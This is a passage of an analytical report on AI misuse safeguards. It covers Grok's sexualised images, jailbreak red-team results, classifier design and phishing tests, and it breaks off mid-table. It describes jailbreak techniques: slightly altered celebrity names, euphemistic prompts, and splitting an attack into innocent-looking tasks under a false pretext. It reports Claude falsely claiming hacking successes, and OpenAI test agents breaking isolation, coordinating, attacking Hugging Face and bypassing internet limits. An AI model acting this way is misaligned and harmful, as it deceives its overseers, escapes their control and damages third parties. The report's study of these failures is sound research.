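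The centre's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the centre counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It did not look at the prompts, so the total includes pictures of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. AFP notes that the centre did not say how many images were made without the consent of the person shown. It would therefore be inaccurate to describe the estimated three million sexualised images as three million victims.

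Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure using a different method. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. They intended this estimate to be conservative, and it excludes men and children, so it is compatible with the higher figure.

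Evidence on consent is indirect. AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that users often wanted to alter someone else's picture, although that figure covers requests of every kind.

For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted about 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Videos take more work than single images, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the centre's total is far larger. That total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute, so a filter installed a day earlier might have prevented more than a quarter of a million.

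### What the restrictions left open

On X, about half of the images that AI Forensics collected in late December showed people in minimal attire, but by 13–14 January fewer than a tenth did. This comparison can't separate the effect of new filters from that of the restriction to paying users, which had excluded most of the people making requests.

Other parts of the service changed less. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X now ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Siddiqui and colleagues confirmed that people in the United States could still use the app to put real people in revealing clothing. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children that the centre had identified were still on X on 15 January.

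Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, told Grok that the person had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the full results. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, including 17 where a reporter had said that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. It complied with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, but with so few requests the drop could be chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test did not measure whether Grok would have refused it.

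They also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The companies behind them face the same press and many of the same laws as xAI. The refusals fit the idea that developers guard against visible abuse, which makes Grok the exception. The most likely explanation, given by Siddiqui and colleagues, is that xAI was far behind its rivals and saw sexual content as a way to catch up.

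xAI's staffing suggests that it spent little on safeguards of any kind, not that it neglected visible abuse in order to concentrate on catastrophe. Its AI safety team, whose job included stopping users from building cyberweapons, had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens on similar teams. xAI did say that it filtered requests about biological and chemical weapons.

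After the scandal, xAI began hiring for safety. One advertised job was to build machine-learning tools that detect "abuse, spam, and child safety" violations. The third link of the inoculation argument therefore held, because a public disaster did lead to investment. Judging by that advertisement, some of the money went into defences against the kind of abuse behind the scandal. But xAI was also enlarging the team responsible for graver threats, so some of the investment could help defend against those too.

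### The investigations since January

Regulators have been slower to reach verdicts than xAI was to change its product. In October 2026, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom announced that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. It had not yet issued a provisional finding, but it had won several changes. X closed a gap that let accounts without an age check see pornography. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, stopped people in the UK from making or viewing pornographic images with the separate Grok app, and from having sexually explicit conversations with companions such as Ani.

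Ofcom obtained the changes to the app even though gaps in British law prevented it from investigating how the app creates illegal images. Ofcom also says that xAI had already restricted images of real people in revealing attire on the separate service in January. The Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain were still getting such images late that month, so either the restriction came after their test or it did not work reliably.

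The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. The case was still undecided in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She argues that the company had removed Grok's protections, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

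In the United States, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over the images, on 23 November. The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX* adds that individuals had brought more than a dozen other suits. Virginia makes the commercial argument bluntly, alleging that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports. No court has tested these allegations. The company maintains that it tightened its protections promptly once it learned of the misuse, but this is hard to reconcile with the warnings that former employees say they gave in 2025.

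The scandal also led the EU to ban AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the day the ban took effect. Those sites depend on the service that the ban forbids, and they have no wider reputation to protect.

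### Microsoft's image tool and OpenAI's Sora

Two older cases involve companies that already had safeguards when the scandal broke. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and one post drew tens of millions of views before X removed it. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a group on the messaging service Telegram, whose members recommended Microsoft's free image generator, Designer. Designer refused prompts containing a celebrity's name, but the group got around this by altering the name slightly and describing sexual scenes without sexual words. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* (2024) that these tricks stopped working within days.

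A Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, said he had warned the company the month before about a weakness in the OpenAI model behind the tool. Microsoft replied that his technique did not get past the filters in its own products. In March Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that the tool also made violent and sexual pictures from harmless prompts. After CNBC covered the complaint, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts CNBC had described. CNBC's *Microsoft begins blocking some terms that caused its AI tool to create violent, sexual images* (2024) found that other prompts still produced gore. Blocking the exact words in a news story is an easy response to bad publicity, but it does little to stop an abuser who can choose different words.

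When OpenAI launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025, it already required living people to opt in before other users could put them in a video, but it allowed videos of historical figures. Users soon made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop depicting him while OpenAI strengthened its rules, and that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness had also appeared in videos without his permission. On 20 October, in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, OpenAI said it had strengthened the protections for people who had not opted in.

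OpenAI responded within three weeks of launch, much as xAI did, but the pressure on it was different because the complaints came from an estate, a union and agencies whose cooperation a video company needs. A less famous family could in principle also ask OpenAI to block videos of a dead relative, but it would first have to find the videos and get the company's attention. Bad publicity seems to help victims fastest when they already have some power.

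### When severe incidents reach the news

A case from late 2025 shows that grave misuse can make headlines before it is too late, so the visibility claim's assumption that it stays hidden is only partly true. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's training by splitting the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets. Claude also falsely reported some successes, such as obtaining passwords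 that did not work.

Newspapers around the world covered the report. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and, before the public knew about it, had banned the accounts, informed the affected organisations and improved its tools for detecting such attacks. This shows that a company can act on serious misuse without being forced to by a scandal.

The case is weaker evidence about visibility itself. The public heard of the campaign because Anthropic chose to publish, whereas Grok's posts were already public. A company that found similar activity and kept quiet would probably have escaped notice. Publication also suited Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer and wants governments to take AI-enabled hacking seriously. Some security researchers complained that the report contained too little technical detail for outsiders to check. Espionage against thirty organisations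 is grave, but it is far less severe than catastrophic misuse as defined here.

The largest AI safety story of 2026 was an attack that AI agents carried out without being asked to. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

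The companies' response disrupted their work far more than adding a new image filter would have. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

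In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

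These decisions suggest that companies care about more than slurs and nude images. The shelved model had not caused a public scandal, and holding it back meant giving up sales. But OpenAI was already facing a Senate inquiry over the Hugging Face attack and an FTC investigation of the whole industry, so it had strong reasons to avoid another incident. The companies also applied the lessons mostly to controlling their own agents, and a better-isolated test environment does not stop a person from asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

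### What incident counts can and cannot add

Counts of incidents by type, like a handful of famous cases, depend partly on what the press covers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* took its total from the AI Incident Database, which listed 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for the year before. Because that database relies on news reports, some of the rise may reflect reporters' growing interest in AI, and a count by type would have the same flaw. If sexual deepfakes outnumbered attempts to make weapons by a hundred to one, the ratio would reflect both how often each happens and how often anyone finds out and writes about it.

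The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its entry *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) is an AI-written summary of the Reuters test. That test, which involved nine reporters and about a hundred prompts, was recorded as one incident. Three million images might also be recorded as one, so the number of entries doesn't measure harm.

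Case reports leave out safeguards that work. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama had presumably long refused requests to undress people in photos, but those refusals became news only because Reuters compared them with Grok's behavior. Likewise, if a classifier blocks a would-be poisoner's first question, there is usually no victim for the press to report on. The developer may not know whether the person it blocked was planning a murder or studying chemistry. Well-known failures therefore can't show how a company divides its effort among different dangers.

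Companies' own figures do little to fill this gap. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta, in preliminary findings, of doing too little against scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission said it had found millions of deceptive advertisements that users in the EU had seen billions of times. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in a year. Both figures may be right, but nobody can work out what share Meta caught without knowing how many scam advertisements criminals submitted in total.

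## Outside tests of safeguards against different kinds of misuse

The British government's AI Security Institute has a red team, a group of experts who deliberately attack safeguards to find out how well they work. Over two years, it has tested most of the leading developers' safeguards. The best-defended model it describes held out far longer against requests about biological weapons than against other harmful requests. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if commercial and reputational incentives steered safeguards toward visible everyday abuse.

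### How long an expert needs to break a model

The red team rates a safeguard by the working time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines a strong universal jailbreak as one that reliably draws out forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. That is much harder than getting one shocking reply. Someone trying to grow a virus needs correct answers to a long series of questions, so a trick that works once is of little use to them.

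The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The tester got past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, because a weakness that was already public worked on it. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the tester had to devise a new attack. The Institute thinks a novice would need far longer, but its experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

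If a group prepared to spend months on a weapon has a member who is good at jailbreaks, a seven-hour safeguard delays it by only about a day. The safeguard is a bigger obstacle for people without that skill, and the company may also detect them through account monitoring during hours of failed attempts. The UK AI Security Institute points out another limit of the comparison, which is that it records how often the model complied, and a model can comply with a wrong answer or with one that a novice couldn't follow.

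Comparing different kinds of request to the same model is more informative about the visibility claim. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the red team, says his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break its safeguards against other harmful requests.

Davies describes how a model looks robust in its system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, and then somebody posts a toxic reply from it soon after release. Both impressions are correct because they concern different requests. If fear of embarrassment had decided where this developer put its effort, we would expect the model to resist offensive requests for hours and give way on requests about pathogens within minutes.

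The thirtyfold gap shows that safeguards were stronger against biological misuse than against other misuse, but not that they were stronger against catastrophic misuse in general than against everyday abuse. The Institute puts everything that isn't biological into one category and doesn't list what it tested, so some of those requests may have concerned hacking, which can also be catastrophic. Davies calls the protected set of biological requests "pretty narrow", and the Institute found that even within a category models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. The gap also doesn't show that the company divided its effort correctly, because thirty times the resistance could still be too little if a biological attack carries a thousand times the expected harm of the other misuse.

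Safeguards against hacking seem to have improved since then. In May 2026 the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This was a different model from the one Davies described, and the newspaper doesn't say whether the jailbreak was universal. But six hours is much closer to the biological figure than to 10 minutes, which suggests that OpenAI had added serious protection against a second kind of catastrophic misuse.

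The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may soon be a poor measure of its strength. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, each further attack takes much less of an expert's time, though it still uses computing power and leaves traces that a company can look for.

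### Investment or an easier problem

Safeguards against biological misuse may be stronger because companies worked harder on them, or because such misuse is easier to block. The UK AI Security Institute believes the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into building, testing and running it. But it also says that misuse that resembles few legitimate requests may be easier to block without hindering honest users.

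An example with invented numbers shows how much the second explanation could matter. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day for help with persuasive emails, 1,000 of them from fraudsters. It also receives 1,000 requests for dangerous details about a pathogen, 10 of them from would-be attackers. The company has a filter for each kind of request, and each filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The email filter stops 900 requests from fraudsters and blocks about 100,000 from honest customers. The pathogen filter stops nine requests from attackers and blocks about 10 from scientists. Although the two filters are equally accurate, a company could easily accept only the pathogen filter.

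This explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Instructions for making a pathogen had just as few legitimate uses when the Institute broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes. By the time it tested the second, several companies had added new safety training and real-time monitoring, and were working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The Institute doesn't name the two systems, so they may come from different companies, in which case the difference in effort would be between companies rather than between years. Nonconsensual sexual images of real people also have hardly any legitimate use, yet xAI's Grok made them. So a safeguard is easier to build when the material it blocks has few legitimate uses, but a company still has to decide to build it.

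Safeguards don't seem to improve much by themselves as models get more capable. Davies says some people once expected that they would, because a clever enough model would recognise what an attacker was up to. The Institute tested this using a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found an *R²* of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability account for a little under 10% of the differences in robustness. Davies sees a slight upward trend in the data, but nothing on the scale of the fortyfold difference between the two systems. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer hasn't improved its defences to match.

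The low figure makes capability an unlikely cause, but it doesn't prove that effort is the cause. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people or dollars went into each safeguard, and the Institute reports no measure of effort to compare with robustness. The Institute's conclusion is a judgement, though a well-informed one, since its red team works with developers to find and fix weaknesses and sees some of what they have built.

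That cooperation may explain part of the gap. A government body concerned with national security has good reason to test biological safeguards closely, and companies fix the flaws it finds. Companies therefore get skilled outside testing of their biological safeguards without having to employ the testers, but they may get less of this help with their scam safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's interests do extend beyond weapons. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with the voice-generation company ElevenLabs to study the security and social effects of voice AI, which fraudsters use to imitate people.

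### What a weapons classifier does and costs

Much of the extra protection for biology comes from dedicated classifiers. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it builds them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For instance, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help someone obtain restricted chemicals.

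A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of example questions and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords the examples and adds known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

Anthropic trained two classifiers this way. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After *k* tokens it estimates

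*p*(harmful | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ),

the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given what has appeared so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attackers and more chemistry students.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, although some people extracted harmful information.

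The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more lenient system to guard against chemical weapons misuse. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about one extra refusal in every 260 requests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours are evidence about the strict prototype, not about the lenient system with the low refusal rate.

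At an overhead of 23.7%, a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay an extra $237 million, several times the price of the safeguards in the earlier worked example. Anthropic's researchers reduced the overhead within a year. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. They then added a first check for all traffic that takes little compute, so that the more compute-intensive classifier has to examine only suspicious conversations. Finally, they based the first check on a probe, a simple formula that requires almost no extra compute because it uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes.

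The researchers tested each stage with paid attackers and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack prompts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
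| One classifier that reads question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same with a cheap first check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with the probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. If the same ratio applies to the 2025 overhead of 23.7%, the final system would add less than 1% to the computing bill, and the company that would have paid $237 million would pay about $8 million. Running costs are therefore a poor excuse for a large developer that still has no such classifier.

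The evidence that the newer system is harder to jailbreak is weaker. At the older system's rate, 198,000 prompts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but when they reran the older design, its rate was only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is modest.

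The remaining refusals probably aren't spread evenly. One refusal in 2,000 is negligible for the average customer, but the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists and chemists will be refused much more often than other people. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute first check, though this took a lot of work and automated tools.

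### Differences between companies

Industry averages don't show how much safeguards vary between companies. When the red team tested recent models from different companies on biological misuse, it broke some in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. The Institute doesn't name the companies, which probably helps it stay on good terms with developers but leaves customers and lawmakers unable to tell which ones are behind.

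FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, does publish names. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers attacked four leading models with several hundred thousand automated prompts under identical conditions. They estimated how much an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The fields included chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attack.

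They found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one with this method would probably cost more than $14,000. They found one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Grok 4.5 was the weakest. A jailbreak that worked in every field cost $58 to find, and one that worked only for cyber attacks cost $24.

The prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. Expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and FAR.AI warns that passing its test doesn't certify a model as secure. Its researchers had tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers before, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic may therefore have fixed some weaknesses that FAR.AI knew how to look for, which would make Claude look a little better than it is. This could hardly explain the more than two-hundredfold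 difference between Claude and Grok.

Google and xAI, the two companies with weaker safeguards, could have closed the gaps with known methods. FAR.AI found that every weakness involved a known class of attack, and that other developers were already running defences against each class.

Grok's result is poor evidence for the visibility claim, since xAI had also done little to prevent the visible abuse behind the sexual-image scandal. Gemini fits the claim better. In January 2026 it refused every request from Reuters reporters for humiliating pictures of real people, but six months later FAR.AI broke its weapons safeguards for the price of a cheap phone. However, the reporters only typed their requests, while FAR.AI used automated attacks. Gemini's image safeguards might have failed just as quickly against the same tools.

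Companies' disclosures about their weapons safeguards vary almost as much as the test results. Anthropic has published its method, its error rates and some of its failures. OpenAI gives some results and describes a layered system of refusal training, classifiers that monitor traffic, and staff who look for abuse afterwards. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also lets outsiders check its work, and the GPT-5.5 system card has a section on the British Institute's tests of the model's cyber safeguards.

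With a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may notice and ban somebody who keeps trying. The calculation shows why training the model isn't enough by itself, and why it matters what a company says about its monitoring.

xAI has said much less. In xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the company lists refusal training, a system that rejects harmful requests before they reach the model, and monitoring after release. It doesn't say how often the filter misses a dangerous request or how long it withstands a skilled attacker. Its main evidence is a test by LatchBio, which publishes benchmarks for AI in biology. The test contains 46 hazardous tasks that look like ordinary research, along with routine ones. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2%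 of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model in the comparison managed more than half on both.

That is a good result on a hard test, and it suggests that xAI had improved on Grok 4.5, but Grok still failed to refuse about four in ten of the hazardous tasks. LatchBio tested whether the model could recognise a hidden danger, not whether its filters could withstand an attack, and xAI's announcement includes no figures on the latter. xAI also considers the risk of refusing legitimate biology "equally serious" to the risk of helping a malicious user. A company that believes this will set a higher threshold for refusing than one that is more worried about a rare catastrophe.

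Most of these results concern models that stay on their developers' servers. On open-weight models, the UK AI Security Institute mainly reports that attacks are very fast. Early evidence suggests that leaving dangerous material out of the training data keeps a model from learning some harmful skills, but nobody yet knows how precisely this works. The Institute doesn't report whether open-weight developers protect biology more than other subjects. It cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore only provide time to prepare, the adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

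### Phishing emails and sexual images

Scams are among the most common kinds of everyday abuse, and the safeguards against them looked weak in the best-known outside test. In *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a September 2025 special report, Reuters journalists asked six chatbots to write emails that would trick older people out of their money. Grok wrote one when asked. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek mostly refused when the request was plainly fraudulent, but all complied after a little coaxing or a simple excuse. OpenAI's GPT-5, then new, first replied that such an email would be a scam and could cause real harm, but wrote three after minimal persuasion.

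The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email that would cheat pensioners out of their life savings, then answered the same request a few minutes later in a new conversation. A tester who tries each prompt only once can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model refuses.

Reuters and the Harvard phishing researcher Fred Heiding then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% of them, around a dozen people, clicked on a link. The cybersecurity company Proofpoint found a rate of 5.8% in millions of simulated scam emails that its clients had sent to their own employees. The difference doesn't show that chatbots write better scams than people do, because the volunteers were older and the reporters had picked the nine most convincing emails out of several dozen. The trial does show that the output was good enough to fool some of its intended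 victims, which a count of refusals can't show.

Reporters without special training thus got past scam safeguards easily, while experts needed hours to get past the best biological ones. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the reporters wanted one usable email at a time and the Institute wanted a method that works across a whole category. Even so, a company whose first concern was everyday abuse would be unlikely to have left its scam safeguards this weak. American police and regulators had been warning about phishing for years, and people report it to the FBI more often than any other cybercrime. OpenAI had noted in March 2023 that GPT-4 was useful for drafting phishing emails, and had trained the model to refuse such malicious requests.

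Some of these failures are excusable because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a model often can't distinguish a fraudulent email from an honest one. That doesn't excuse cases where the user openly said the purpose was theft.

Former OpenAI employees add a commercial reason. Steven Adler, who did safety research there, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. Dave Willner, who led the trust and safety team, said that to keep their products competitive, companies weigh missed abuse against wrongly refused requests. Companies face the same pressure over biology, but filtering biology requests turns away far fewer customers.

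Safeguards held up better against requests for sexual images of real people than against requests for scams, at least when ordinary users made them. ChatGPT and Gemini refused every request in the January 2026 test that exposed Grok, although both had given in to requests for phishing emails a few months earlier. This fits the prediction that companies guard best against harm that people can see and trace to a product. But the phishing testers coaxed chatbots that refused, and the reporters in the January test did not, which may explain some of the difference.

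One company acted on the phishing report. Google told Reuters that it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards, but it declined to describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini became better at spotting fraud or only at refusing the kind of email in the report.

Companies can also fight scams after the model has answered, which tests of refusals don't measure. OpenAI said its investigators look for fraud and cut off the accounts responsible, and Anthropic said it had caught and banned people who used Claude for phishing. Yet three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT there to translate messages, play roles and answer their victims' questions. Neither company has said what share of the fraudsters on its service it catches.

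## What published research, staffing and surveys show about priorities

Testing a finished safeguard shows how long it holds up but not how much work went into it, so outsiders have to infer where AI companies put their effort from the research they publish, the people they employ and the misuse they report. Two large studies have counted the research, but they counted different things, so people can cite them to support opposite conclusions.

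### Eighty papers on large-scale risk

Delaney and colleagues collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if one of the companies had put it on its website or employed its first author. They sorted the 80 papers they found into research areas, and added two areas that other researchers were exploring but these companies had not published on. They then asked how research in each area would benefit a company through a better reputation, easier dealings with regulators, or more useful products.

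| Research area | Papers | Share | Expected effect on a company's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | 39% | Fewer offensive or insensitive answers |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | 19 | 24% | Weak with customers, stronger with technical recruits |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Fewer embarrassing surprises |
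| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% | A credible claim to be safe, if the model passes |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% | Small, since most of the danger lies in the future |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | A name for being reliable |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | 3% | Small, as the work is speculative |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Fewer damaging leaks, for instance of personal data |
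| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | 1% | Small, and publicity could backfire |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | Small, since it is hard to say whose system failed |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Mostly among experts |

Training on human feedback gives companies every benefit that Delaney and colleagues considered. It helps prevent offensive answers, and it makes a chatbot less likely to give advice on committing crimes, which regulators might forbid. But they thought the largest benefit was usefulness, because a model trained this way responds to what the user wants instead of just continuing the text. The 39% therefore doesn't measure fear of embarrassment, since a company that didn't care about its image would still do a lot of this research.

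Research on deliberately misaligned models has much less to offer a company, although Anthropic's researchers pioneered it. Researchers build a fairly simple model with a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive, and test whether safety training removes it, much as biologists study a disease in mice. Customers and reporters care more about visible safeguards such as content filters, and may be alarmed that a company built a deceptive AI on purpose. The work also creates a legal risk, since a court may more readily find a company negligent if its own experiments had shown how its product could be unsafe.

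Reputational incentives only loosely match the paper counts in the rest of the table. Interpretability came second with 19 papers, although customers hardly notice it. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain them better than incentives do. Honesty should help a company's reputation and sales, but it was the subject of only three papers. The same researchers counted the papers and judged the incentives, so even a close match would not have been an independent test.

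The study's exclusions are a bigger problem for the visibility claim. It counted only work relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse. That left out the many tests for hate speech, stereotypes and privacy violations, as well as research on making models forget personal data, which is where unlearning began. The table would look the same however many papers the three companies had published on stopping sexual deepfakes. It shows how they divided their published work among large-scale risks, but can't show whether they neglected those risks in favour of everyday abuse.

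Much of the table isn't about misuse either. The most relevant categories are robustness, safety evaluations and unlearning, which together account for 21 papers, about a quarter of the total. Robustness covers both failures that embarrass a company, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users, and the danger that a jailbreak gets bioweapon advice out of a model. Companies have a good reason to keep robustness work secret, because a paper on resisting attacks can help attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore think robustness is less neglected than its ten papers suggest.

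A company that designs its own safety evaluations can shape them to suit itself, and it gains more from a test its model passes. Nine papers on evaluations could therefore reflect serious concern about dangerous abilities, a wish to influence future regulation, or both.

The count is also old for this field. It ends before Anthropic published its 2025 and 2026 work on weapons classifiers, which would have added to the research on robustness against catastrophic misuse.

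### A wider count that finds everyday harms neglected

Strauss and colleagues used a much broader definition of safety, which included harm from products already in use. They started from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used keywords and an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used an AI model to assign each one to one of eight categories. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half a paper.

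Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research, compared with 12% at the universities. Within safety, the companies shifted toward alignment and testing, which left work on bias mostly to academics. The companies rarely published papers on policy or on the effects of deployed products throughout the period.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, but the 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which had nothing to do with safety.

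Their counts become more interesting when divided by each group's total output of about 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities.

| Subject of the search | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
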